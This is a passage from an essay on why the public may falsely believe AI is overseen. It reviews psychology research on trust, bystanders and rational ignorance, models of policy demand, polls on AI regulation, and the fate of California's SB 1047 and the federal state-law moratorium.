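Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the five studies. In a follow-up, *When government confidence undermines public involvement in modern disasters*, Shepherd and Kay (2014) looked at the economic crisis and the 2010 BP oil spill. They reported that people were less inclined to learn about these events when they saw the government as competent and able to act. This supports the last step of the chain, from trust to avoidance, but it comes from the same two researchers.

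Researchers have tested the broader theory and found little support for it. In an influential 2008 experiment with only about nine people in each group, Kay and colleagues asked people to recall a pleasant event that they either had or hadn't controlled. Those who recalled an uncontrolled event then believed more strongly in a God who controls the world. In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019), including Kay, registered their methods in advance and repeated the experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States.

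Recalling an uncontrolled event did not appear to strengthen belief in a controlling God. On a seven-point scale, Americans who recalled such an event averaged 3.37, and the others averaged 3.20. Dutch participants who recalled one averaged 2.55, below the others' 2.76. In the United States, the data were about 11 times more likely if the memory task had no effect than if it had the predicted effect, and in the Netherlands they were about 5 times more likely.

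The memory task also failed to make people feel less in control of their lives, perhaps because the events they recalled were so pleasant. One man remembered a neighbour secretly paying for dinner. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when people do lose control. It also concerned God, not government, and Shepherd and Kay's complex texts did make people feel that they understood less. So the result is only indirect evidence against their chain, though it does weaken the theory they built on. Hoogeveen and colleagues also found that Americans who felt less in control of their lives believed more strongly in a controlling God, which fits the theory, but they found no such link among the Dutch.

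FORRT's *God and the government*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only recorded replication of the 2008 work. Another entry, *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, covers a related claim that people defend their society's way of doing things when something threatens it. Kakimoto and colleagues tested that claim in two preregistered experiments in Japan, published in 2026, and did not find the predicted effects.

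In 2000 the psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich reported, from a sample of 90 students, that people who trusted the authorities saw hazards as less risky, but only when they felt they knew little about the hazard. If so, people use trust as a substitute for knowledge. In a preregistered replication, *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (2024), Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues asked 1,070 people the same questions about 33 risks and found the opposite pattern. Trust was slightly more closely related to perceived risk among people who felt they knew a lot (a standardised slope of −0.18) than among those who felt they knew little (−0.15).

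In analyses they had not fully planned in advance, Pauer and colleagues found a pattern closer to what compensatory control theory predicts. Trust was a little more closely related to perceived risk among people who felt they had too little personal control (a slope of −0.13, compared with −0.10 for people with more control). The difference was larger for risks that people often encountered (−0.27 and −0.20) and absent for risks they seldom encountered (−0.17 for both groups). Nobody has encountered an AGI, so it belongs with the seldom-encountered risks, where the results supported the theory least.

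Pauer and colleagues mention AI in their abstract as an example of a complex risk, but it wasn't among the 33 risks they asked about, which included bicycles, nuclear weapons, social media and asteroid impacts. Asteroids may be the closest match to AGI, because they are potentially catastrophic and outside everyone's experience. For asteroids, trust mattered more to people who felt ignorant, as Siegrist and Cvetkovich had reported. However, this is one result picked out of 33, and average confidence in the authorities on asteroids was only 3.18 out of 7.

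The simple correlations in the same data test Shepherd and Kay's chain more directly. If ignorance and lack of control lead to trust, people who feel ignorant or powerless should trust the authorities more. But felt knowledge was almost unrelated to trust, with a correlation of 0.06, and people who felt less control trusted the authorities less (r = 0.27 between control and trust). Climate change had one of the lowest scores for personal control and the lowest for confidence in the authorities. The truck driver who told the Associated Press that he couldn't do anything to control AI didn't say that the government could. These correlations don't rule out that a complicated article briefly raises someone's trust, but they make it unlikely that powerlessness is a major source of trust in everyday life.

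Gibbs, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers have tested the theory mostly in Western countries. It may work differently elsewhere. Satisfaction with AI safeguards is highest in countries such as India, China and Nigeria, where researchers have tested the theory much less.

### Other people's calm

People also judge danger by watching each other. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had male students fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 reported the smoke within six minutes. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 1 in 10 reported it.

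The researchers also tested eight groups of three real participants. If each had behaved as he would have done alone, with a 75 per cent chance of reporting the smoke, the chance that at least one of the three would report it was

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98

Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, or 38 per cent. Each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, so each saw two calm people and concluded that nothing was wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately have doubts but wrongly think the others don't.

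Students who stayed put said afterwards that there was no fire, and explained the smoke as steam, smog or vapour from the air conditioning. They did not say that someone else was dealing with the fire. So pluralistic ignorance leads people to think the risk isn't real, which is different from thinking that responsible people are managing it.

Another experiment by Darley and Latané comes closer to the claim about responsible adults. Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom, until one participant seemed to have a seizure. Among students who thought nobody else was listening, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. This fell to 62 per cent among those who thought one other person was listening, and 31 per cent among those who thought four were. They could tell themselves that somebody else had probably gone for help already, which psychologists call diffusion of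 responsibility. They weren't copying each other's calm, because they couldn't see how anyone else was reacting.

The same thing could happen with AI if someone notices a danger, knows that many others have noticed it too, and concludes that one of them must be acting. This explanation fits Aschenbrenner's account of his own mistake well, since he saw so many people worrying about AI online that he assumed plenty of them were working on it. It fits most of the public less well, because people have to believe there is an emergency before they can leave it to somebody else.

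Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate how passive crowds are. In 2020 Richard Philpot and colleagues published a study of security-camera footage of 219 public fights and arguments in three countries. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and someone was more likely to step in when more bystanders were present. But a passer-by can pull two people apart, and a student in an experiment can knock on a door. No single action by an ordinary person would make AGI safe, so someone who does nothing about it may just not know what to do.

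### The fire alarm argument

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that a fire alarm is weak evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false alarms or drills, and that its main use is to make leaving socially acceptable. When it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

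Yudkowsky thought that nothing would play this role for AGI. After each advance, a respectable expert could still say that AGI was decades away, and researchers who disagreed would risk looking hysterical. People waiting for an unmistakable sign would therefore still be waiting when it was too late. As evidence that even experts can be surprised, he noted that two years before Wilbur Wright achieved powered flight, Wright thought it was 50 years away. Three years before Enrico Fermi ran the first nuclear reactor, he had put the chance that a chain reaction was possible at about 10 per cent.

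These examples show that the people closest to a breakthrough can fail to see it coming, but not how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose cases in which the technology arrived. Someone could make an equally striking list of experts who expected fusion power or fully self-driving cars far too early.

The essay is mainly about when researchers and informed onlookers will act, not whether the public thinks someone is in charge. Its argument also works best where people hide their concern, but many Americans tell pollsters they are concerned about AI. They could still underestimate how many others share that concern. In a 2022 study, Gregg Sparkman and colleagues found that 66 to 80 per cent of Americans supported various major climate policies, but that Americans on average estimated this support at 37 to 43 per cent. A pollster could test for the same mistake with AI by asking people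 whether they are worried and what share of the country they think is worried. If the guesses were far too low, pluralistic ignorance would help explain why worried people seldom raise the subject.

The events of 2026 partly test the argument. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI spoke of a "warning shot", and regulators in several countries opened inquiries. Governments and companies could therefore react to a visible failure before AGI arrived without looking foolish. But they were reacting to break-ins, which officials already recognized as a problem, so they could demand answers about a hacked server without taking a view on whether AI could permanently escape human control.

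### Announcements that sound like control

People may also assume that someone is in charge because companies and governments announce efforts to manage the risks. When a company publishes a safety framework or a government hosts a summit, people who see the headline may mistake the announcement for a working system of control. They may then stop worrying without ever learning that the commitment was voluntary.

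At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Neither agreement gave anyone the power to stop a model's release, nor did the White House accord of 2026. The political scientist Murray Edelman described this general pattern in his 1964 book *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*, arguing that a law or a new agency often calms a large, unorganised public that cares about an issue, while well-organised industries make sure that the law or agency changes little.

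Announcements about AI rules and company safety frameworks can explain the public's calm only if people hear them, and most apparently don't. Few Americans know of any rule on AI, and most have no opinion of Anthropic, so its safety framework is unlikely to reassure them.

Even a vague impression of an institution might be enough to make people trust it. *A longitudinal and experimental study of the impact of knowledge* compared people who were given extra information about the institutions that regulate water with a group who were given none. Trust in the institutions rose in both groups, mostly early in the study, and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that people may have become familiar with the institutions by repeatedly answering questions about them. If so, hearing a few times that an "AI safety institute" exists could reassure people who have no idea what it does. However,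 water regulators have real powers, and people who drink the water every day have some evidence that the system works.

People who hear an announcement also have to believe it. Few Americans think AI companies' proposals for regulation are sincere. People might be more likely to believe a promise from a government or an independent institute, but most Americans have little confidence in the government on AI either.

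An announcement can alarm people as easily as it reassures them. Someone who reads that 28 countries have met to discuss catastrophic harm from AI learns that officials are working on the problem, and also that officials think a catastrophe is possible. The second may be more surprising to someone who had never thought about the risk. People who already knew about the danger and wanted to hear that someone was dealing with it are more likely to be reassured. Many of them are politicians, journalists and investors, so announcements could affect policy without changing public opinion much.

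### Ignorance that makes sense

Finding out who oversees AI takes time, and one voter can do little with the answer. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that it is therefore reasonable for most voters to stay poorly informed about most issues. Economists call this rational ignorance. In a simple version, learning about an issue is worth the trouble only if

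p × q × B > c

where p is the chance that one vote decides the election, q the chance that learning more leads the voter to a better choice, B the value of the better result and c the cost of learning.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Nate Silver and the economist Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Suppose that learning about AI policy takes ten hours, that the voter values each hour at $20, and that there is a 1 in 10 chance that it changes her vote for the better. The cost is $200, so B must be worth more than

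$200 × 60 million × 10 = $120 billion

No policy is worth $120 billion to one person, so a voter who thinks only of herself shouldn't bother reading about AI policy. But spread over about 340 million Americans, $120 billion is only around $350 each. A voter who cares about everyone else as much as herself, and who believes that the right policy could prevent a disaster, has a good reason to do the reading. Rational ignorance therefore explains why people stay ignorant if they are selfish, doubt the risk or don't think that elections affect AI policy, but it doesn't explain why someone who cares about other people and takes extinction seriously would.

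Most Americans consider themselves knowledgeable about AI, but few know of a rule that governs it. One possible reason is that learning to use a chatbot is useful the same day, even if nobody else learns, whereas learning about AI law is useful only if many other people do it too.

Rational ignorance explains why people don't know who is in charge, but not why they would assume that somebody is. That assumption is a guess based on other things they buy. Officials inspect restaurants, certify aircraft and approve drugs, so it's natural to suppose that somebody also checks AI. Shepherd and Kay describe a similar habit of leaving health to doctors and buildings to engineers. They cite a survey in which 88 per cent of American adults thought it very important for politicians to understand economics, but only 62 per cent thought it very important for ordinary citizens to understand it.

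People who assume that somebody has checked a product are usually right, and the assumption saves them a lot of effort. They can learn to make it just from a lifetime of using products that somebody had checked, without feeling anxious about losing control, seeing calm bystanders or reading press releases. That makes it the most plausible source of false reassurance about AI, although nobody seems to have tested it directly. Researchers could test it by asking people how strictly they think the law regulates drugs, aircraft, toys and AI. If people who think the law is strict on the first three also think so about AI, whatever their feelings about the technology, they are probably generalising from other products.

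### How to tell the causes apart

A simple alternative to all these explanations is that people don't press for action on AI because they care more about other things or doubt that the risk is real. This must be at least partly true of many Americans. AI ranks low among their political priorities, even though most think the government has done too little to regulate it. Those who think so are probably not staying quiet because they believe the government has done enough.

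The remaining Americans' silence is harder to interpret, because each explanation predicts it. But the explanations make different predictions about how people will respond to new information.

| Explanation | Offered a short article with bad news about AI oversight | Told that no official approval is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that grows out of dependence | Avoids it, especially if the danger seems close | Plays down the news to protect the trust |
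| Other people's calm | May read it, then looks to see how others react | Changes little until others show concern |
| Reassuring announcements | Reads it | Is surprised and wants more rules |
| Rational ignorance, with a guess based on other products | Reads it, because it costs almost nothing | Is surprised and wants more rules, but may not act |
| Other priorities, or doubt about the risk | May or may not read it | Changes little, even if surprised |

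Offering people an easy two-minute article can separate motivated avoidance from rational ignorance. People who are uninformed only because learning takes effort have no reason to refuse the article or to prefer good news to bad, while people protecting their trust in the government have a reason to do both.

Researchers could test whether people fail to act on AI risk because they wrongly believe someone is in charge or because they have other priorities. They would first ask people whether the law requires official approval for new AI models and how real they think the danger is. They would then tell a random half that the United States requires no such approval, and see whether people do something that takes a little effort or money, such as writing to a politician or giving up part of their survey payment. If false reassurance was holding people back, those who had believed approval was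 required should now act more often than similar people who were not told. If people had other priorities, many would be surprised but still do nothing. Comparing people who had rated the danger as real with those who hadn't could show whether people did nothing because they were busy or because they doubted the danger.

A change in the news could provide a rougher test than an experiment would. If prices stopped rising and the war in Iran ended, people would have more attention to spare. Under the rival explanation, AI should then climb the list of voters' priorities even if nobody had learned anything new about who oversees it. If false reassurance were the main cause, AI should stay near the bottom until people learned that the oversight they had assumed did not exist.

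## How perceived oversight changes the demand for policy

People who think strict rules on AI already exist have less reason to ask for new ones. How much this weakens the pressure on governments depends on how far people overestimate the rules and how much they care about AI. A simple model from political science helps compare the two effects.

### The public as a thermostat

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off once it is warm enough. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, argued that public opinion behaves in much the same way. If people want more defence spending than they are getting, they tell pollsters so, and they stop once spending has risen enough. This pattern is called a thermostatic response. As an equation,

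R = P* − P

where P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the level that exists, and R is the demand for more. If R is negative, the public wants less. Nobody needs to have an exact budget in mind for the model to work, as long as some people want more than others.

Wlezien tested the model on American surveys from 1977 to 1991 that asked whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. He measured demand as the share who said "too little" minus the share who said "too much". When Congress approved 1 per cent more for defence, after inflation, demand fell by about 2.7 points, other things being equal. It rose when Americans came to dislike the Soviet Union more, which he took as a sign that they preferred a higher level of spending. He had only 15 yearly observations, but the result held when he left out the two years with the largest increases.

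People responded far less to social spending. A 1 per cent rise in total spending on cities, education, the environment, health and welfare cut demand by only 0.18 points. Of the five budgets, only welfare had a detectable effect on its own. Wlezien attributed the weaker response to people having less information about these budgets. AI law is probably more like them than like the defence budget, since so few people know of any AI rule. A government could therefore pass an AI law and hardly change demand for regulation, because few people had noticed.

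### When people misjudge the existing rules

People can respond only to the policy they think exists. Wlezien himself wrote that survey answers are anchored to the "actual (or perceived)" level of spending. Let m be the amount by which a person overestimates existing oversight. Perceived oversight is then P + m, and demand becomes

R = P* − P − m

This version is an illustration for AI, not an established model. Suppose oversight runs from 0, for no rules at all, to 10, for a government licence before every large training run. A voter wants level 8 and the law is at level 3. If she knows this, her demand is 8 − 3 = 5. If she thinks the law is at level 6, she overestimates it by m = 3 and her demand falls to 2. She still wants stricter rules, but she asks for a much smaller change than the one that would satisfy her. Her demand disappears only when m reaches 5, the full gap between the current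 law and the level she wants.

People can also underestimate oversight. A Californian who has never heard of SB 53, the state's AI safety law, may believe there are no rules. For her, m is −3 and demand is 8. Only 11 per cent of Americans in the Melbourne study knew of any AI rule, so underestimates may be common. Nobody seems to have measured how common overestimates or underestimates are.

The closest published test again concerns American defence spending. *Mass Media as a Source of Public Responsiveness* (Neuner, Soroka and Wlezien, 2019) used election surveys from 1980 to 1992 that asked people to place both the government's policy and their own preference on a seven-point scale, from greatly decreasing defence spending to greatly increasing it. After controlling for actual spending, party and other characteristics, the paper found that each point higher people placed the government's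 policy was associated with a preference about 0.19 points lower.

So people who think the government is doing more ask for less, but the effect is much weaker than in the formula, where each point of error removes a full point of demand. If the defence result carried over to AI, overestimating oversight by 3 points would cut the voter's demand by about 0.6, from 5 to 4.4. The true effect could be larger, because careless answers make a relationship look weaker than it is. It could also be smaller, because people who want more spending may tend to say that the government is doing too little, which would produce the same correlation even if perception had no effect on demand.

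Neuner and colleagues also studied where people get their impressions of defence spending. They analysed more than 600,000 articles on defence in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and counted sentences that suggested spending was rising or falling. Coverage matched the direction of the budget in 29 of 36 years. But in the researchers' simulation, inaccurate coverage in the 1980s led people to think spending was lower than they would have with accurate coverage, and so to want more of it.

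Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, an interview with Soroka and Wlezien, also reports that news coverage is usually a good signal of which way policy is going. AI oversight may be an exception. Reporters can look up a defence budget, but a headline about a new AI accord suggests that oversight has increased even if no one can enforce the accord.

The thermostat model may not suit AI, for two reasons. First, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that it describes partisan issues, and that nonpartisan ones need a different model. AI regulation has so far divided American parties less than most issues. Second, the model assumes that how much regulation people want doesn't depend on how much they think exists. But someone might reason that if AI were dangerous, the government would have regulated it by now. Learning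 that there are few rules might then make that person less worried about AI, and their demand for regulation might not rise.

### When salience matters more than misperception

Officials have little reason to act on a demand that no one will vote, donate or campaign on. Soroka and Wlezien, in *Degrees of Democracy*, expect both the public's response to policy and the government's response to the public to vary with the salience of the issue. A crude way to include this is to multiply demand by a weight s, which runs from 0 when nobody cares to 1 when the issue decides how people vote:

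pressure = s × (P* − P − m)

With the same voter as before, who wants level 8 when the law is at level 3, the pressure on officials is as follows.

| Salience (s) | She knows the law (m = 0) | She overestimates it by 3 (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Misperception on its own leaves 2 of the original 5 units, or 40 per cent of the pressure. Low salience on its own leaves a fraction s. Low salience therefore does more damage whenever s is below 0.4 or, in general, whenever

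s < 1 − m / (P* − P)

AI ranked 29th of 39 issues for Americans in early 2026, so s was probably well below 0.4, though a ranking can't be converted exactly into a weight. In the earlier example of 80 worried voters, only two wrote to Congress about AI, so s was 2/80, or 0.025. Misperception would have to remove 97.5 per cent of demand to have as large an effect. The table also suggests that a campaign could gain more by raising s than by correcting misperception. If s is 0.1 and everyone overestimates the rules, telling them the truth raises pressure from 0.2 to 0.5, while raising s to 0.5 without correcting them raises it to 1.0.

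In practice, salience and misperception affect each other. *Freedom of the Press and Public Responsiveness* (Hiaeshutter-Rice, Soroka and Wlezien) points out that people who care little about an issue want less information about it, so the supply of information probably shrinks. Low salience can therefore cause misperception. Misperception may also lower salience, because people who believe that someone is handling a problem can attend to other things. If overestimating the rules cut the voter's demand from 5 to 2 and also cut s from 0.4 to 0.1, pressure would fall from 2 to 0.2. A pollster would see only that she ranked AI low, and might wrongly conclude that misperception was not a cause.

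The same researchers compared opinion on welfare spending in 24 countries. They found a thermostatic response where the press was free, but where it wasn't, people seemed less able to notice and respond to policy. Their data don't cover AI, but they give reason to expect larger errors in countries such as China, where most people in the Melbourne study thought AI safeguards were adequate.

Salience also depends on who holds an opinion, since officials worry most about people who vote. For *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), the polling company Verasight surveyed 2,840 registered voters in April 2026 and checked their voting history against commercial voter files. Overall, 57 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI significantly. This rose to 71 per cent among people who had voted in the 2024 primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. A politician might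 be asked to rein in ten or so industries, and voters can hardly treat them all as urgent. Wanting an industry regulated is also different from choosing a candidate on that basis. But the result suggests that polls of all adults slightly understate the pressure politicians could face.

### What people say they want

Poll questions about whether AI should have rules measure P*, the preferred level, while questions about whether the government has done too little measure R. Most polls on specific proposals measure P*.

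The most careful international evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can work out how much each feature matters.

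The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Each participant judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text that gave similar space to benefits and risks.

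People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or roughly 56 per cent of the time compared with 44. The preference is stronger than this makes it look. In about 43 per cent of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so a proposal with that purpose won whatever people thought. If safety won a share x of the remaining pairs, then

0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × x = 0.56

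which gives x ≈ 0.605. When people actually had to choose between safety and innovation, they chose safety about 60 per cent of the time. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong.

Several countries differed from the overall pattern. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, while in China it was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.072). Chinese respondents also preferred national to international rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to share control. Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology firms write the rules, perhaps because they doubted that their government could regulate something so complex.

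Trust in technology firms and trust in government had no significant relationship with how strongly people agreed that AI needs regulation. If trust in whoever is in charge made people think rules were unnecessary, people with more trust should have agreed less. But this question measured P*, so people with more trust may want as much regulation as others and believe that more of it already exists.

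Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with more education, higher incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did. If officials listen more to these people, the pressure for safety rules will be weaker than the average preference suggests.

The experiment covered everyday and military uses of AI, not the training of frontier models. American polls come closer to that subject, and their sponsors have different interests. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a 2025 survey that Gallup worked on with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological competitiveness. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults that ended in early October. The advocacy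 group AIPI polled 1,228 people in January 2025 for Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. Verasight sponsored the June 2026 survey reported in its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*.

| Poll | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Companies must publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems | 89% |
| Verasight | Independent experts must review the most powerful systems before release | 89% |
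| Verasight | The federal government can block a system found to pose a risk | 80% |
| Vigers and Lall | Independent experts should test AI systems before release | 72% |
| Transformer | Companies must meet safety standards and get a government board's approval before release | 73% |
| Bryson Gillette | Slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI | Nearly three-quarters |
| Bryson Gillette | An immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds |

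Of these proposals, the approval board is the closest to a licence, and 74 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans supported it.

The highest figures probably include many people without a firm opinion. Verasight's reported answers on disclosure and independent review range from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose" and add up to 100 per cent, with no category for people who were unsure. On other questions in the same survey, which let respondents say they were unsure, between 33 and 56 per cent did so.

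Question wording also increased support. Four in five people would let the government block a system "found to pose a risk", but only about half would give it the final say when it disagreed with a company about safety. The first question assumes someone has already established the danger, which is what the government and the company would be disputing.

### Whether this support is cheap

A sceptic can say that these polls prove very little, because respondents give up nothing by agreeing to safety tests. Support might collapse if people knew that the rules would delay useful products or help foreign competitors. Pollsters can test this by including those trade-offs in the question.

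Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI and developing it faster. 80 per cent wanted to keep the rules even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9 per cent chose speed. At least some of those who chose rules also cared about international competition, since 79 per cent of respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But slower development is a drawback only to people who want AI to develop quickly. Many Americans think it is already moving too fast, so for them slower development is another benefit of the rules.

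Bryson Gillette's survey asked people about both the potential benefits of AI that could match human experts and risks such as mass unemployment, so they weighed both sides. Although 83 per cent called curing diseases a good reason to develop such AI, 56 per cent said it should never be developed, or should be developed only after confirmation that it could be made safe and controlled. Just 17 per cent wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. However, a campaign group had commissioned the questions.

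AIPI offered the most extreme choice, between a ban on developing more powerful AI and no regulation at all. Forty-eight per cent chose the ban, 18 per cent chose no regulation, and about a third chose neither. No government faces exactly this choice, but the result shows which extreme people dislike more. Support does fall as the proposed policy gets stricter, since 73 per cent had backed an approval board and fewer than half backed a ban.

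The objection is therefore right about the size of the majorities but wrong about their direction. Support is 89 per cent for safety reviews with no stated trade-off, about 60 per cent in Lundgren and Tallberg's choices between safety and innovation, and 48 per cent for a ban, but the more cautious option still gets more support each time. These figures come from different questions and partly from different countries, so they don't measure how fast support falls as the trade-offs grow.

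None of the polls mentions a downside that people would notice in their own lives. In the international survey that Hiaeshutter-Rice and colleagues used, people are reminded that more public spending "could require a tax increase". Pollsters could similarly ask whether people would still want compulsory AI testing if it delayed a new medical treatment by a year, or let a Chinese company release a similar model first. The answers would be better evidence of how governments would fare if they passed such a rule and voters began to feel its effects.

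### What "too little regulation" implies

In Annenberg's survey, 65 per cent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the model, R is above zero for all of them, whatever they believe about existing rules. Overestimating oversight has therefore not stopped most people from wanting more of it.

The survey also limits how many people misperception could have kept from answering "too little". Another 26 per cent thought the government had done about the right amount. If all of them overestimated the rules and would switch to "too little" on learning the truth, that share would rise from 65 to 91 per cent. Some of the 8 per cent who said "too much" might also switch. The real increase would almost certainly be smaller, because some of these people know the law is weak and prefer it that way.

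Bryson Gillette's survey suggests that the mistaken people might tend to be those who know least about what AI can do. About half of all respondents expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, so they can hardly have been counting on strict oversight. Only 15 per cent thought such AI would be prevented altogether, but this figure was 26 per cent among those who knew least and 8 per cent among those who knew most. For superhuman AI, the figures were 31 and 15 per cent. Some of those who expected prevention were thinking of technical obstacles rather than government action, so these figures overstate how many people were relying on a regulator.

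However, the "too little" answer doesn't measure the size of anyone's demand. A voter whose demand is 5 and one whose demand has fallen to 2 both give that answer. Misperception could therefore have more than halved what the 65 per cent would ask for without changing Annenberg's result. For example, someone who believes the law already requires safety tests may want only larger fines, but if she knew the tests were voluntary, she would want the law to require them.

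Pollsters could measure this with the method from the defence surveys. They would ask people to place the oversight they think exists and the oversight they want on the same scale. Each point on the scale would correspond to a concrete rule, such as published safety plans, compulsory outside tests or a licence. Comparing the first answer with the law would give m, and comparing the second with the law would show how much people would ask for if they knew the law.

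## When public opinion has and has not moved AI policy

Most Americans have consistently wanted stricter AI rules, but politicians have vetoed one safety law, passed several weaker ones and settled for a voluntary accord. Voters have had their clearest effect on data centres, which they can ban from their own towns. Public opinion has helped to stop an unpopular proposal on frontier model safety, but it has rarely been enough to get popular ones passed.

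A policy can match public opinion without resulting from it. While promoting a bill against discrimination by algorithms, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the broadcaster KQED that protection from AI was "polling at astronomical rates". She already supported the bill and was using the polls to argue for it. The bill still failed in that session. A politician dropping a position that voters dislike, especially just before an election, is much better evidence that opinion matters. It therefore helps to ask in each case what the public wanted, how much people cared, who opposed it, and whether anyone with power changed their position.

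### The California bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required companies that train the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks. A company that took no precautions could have been liable if its model caused a disaster. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both had polls to show Governor Gavin Newsom. The supporters used David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which described the bill to 800 people as requiring companies to test their models and add reasonable safeguards against disasters such as biological weapons. It mentioned no drawbacks. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, and its poll question ended with a warning about companies leaving the state and small start-ups facing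 fines of tens of millions of dollars, according to The American Prospect. The Chamber said its wording came from the bill. But SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have reached few small start-ups.

Other pollsters tried to be fairer. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gave arguments for and against. AIPI wrote the questions for *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* with Dean Ball, a researcher who is sceptical of AI regulation. USC Today, the University of Southern California's news site, reported a poll that covered the bill alongside crime and local elections.

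| Poll | Position on the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | Used by supporters | 77% | Not reported |
| AIPI | Favours AI regulation | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | One supporter of regulation, one sceptic | Over 60% | About 25% |
| USC Today | None | 57% | 15% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opponent | 28% | 46% |

The university's poll is probably the best guide. It found almost four supporters for every opponent, but 28 per cent of voters took neither side. Support ranges from 28 to 77 per cent depending on the wording, so it can't be very firm, and a governor can safely reject a bill that voters barely know. David Binder Research found that 86 per cent called AI safety rules an important priority for California, but this is weak evidence of salience because respondents didn't have to rank AI against housing or crime.

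Newsom also heard from opponents who cared a great deal about the bill. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) lists eight technology, business and policy groups that wrote to him, and notes opposition from Nancy Pelosi and other Californian members of Congress. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Term limits prevented Newsom from running for governor again, so the state's voters could not punish him at the next election for that office.

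In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security". AI safety writers usually cite the danger of false reassurance as a reason for stricter rules, but Newsom used it to argue against the bill. California's legislature, which has not overridden a veto in more than 40 years, let this one stand.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

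In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The moratorium's defeat was in line with what most voters wanted. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59 per cent of 1,022 voters opposed the moratorium. Among Republicans, 50 per cent opposed it and 31 per cent supported it. The organisation campaigns on children's online safety and was leading a coalition against the moratorium. It also reports a figure of 81 per cent, but that is the share who agreed with a statement worded like a slogan, that states shouldn't have to "sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

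The Senate was less united than the lopsided vote suggests. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so four defections were enough to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, had agreed to a shorter moratorium with Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate. She withdrew her support the night before the vote. The moratorium was then bound to lose, so its supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. A few Republicans had decided the outcome, and they were also hearing from Republican governors, state attorneys general and children's groups.

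Public opinion probably helped those groups. A senator could side with them without annoying many voters, and in the Common Sense Media poll 93 per cent of voters were worried about children seeing sexualised AI content. But many state officials would have objected to losing their powers whatever the polls showed, and no senator is known to have switched because of a poll. The moratorium's opponents also had the easier job, because existing state laws would survive if Congress did nothing.

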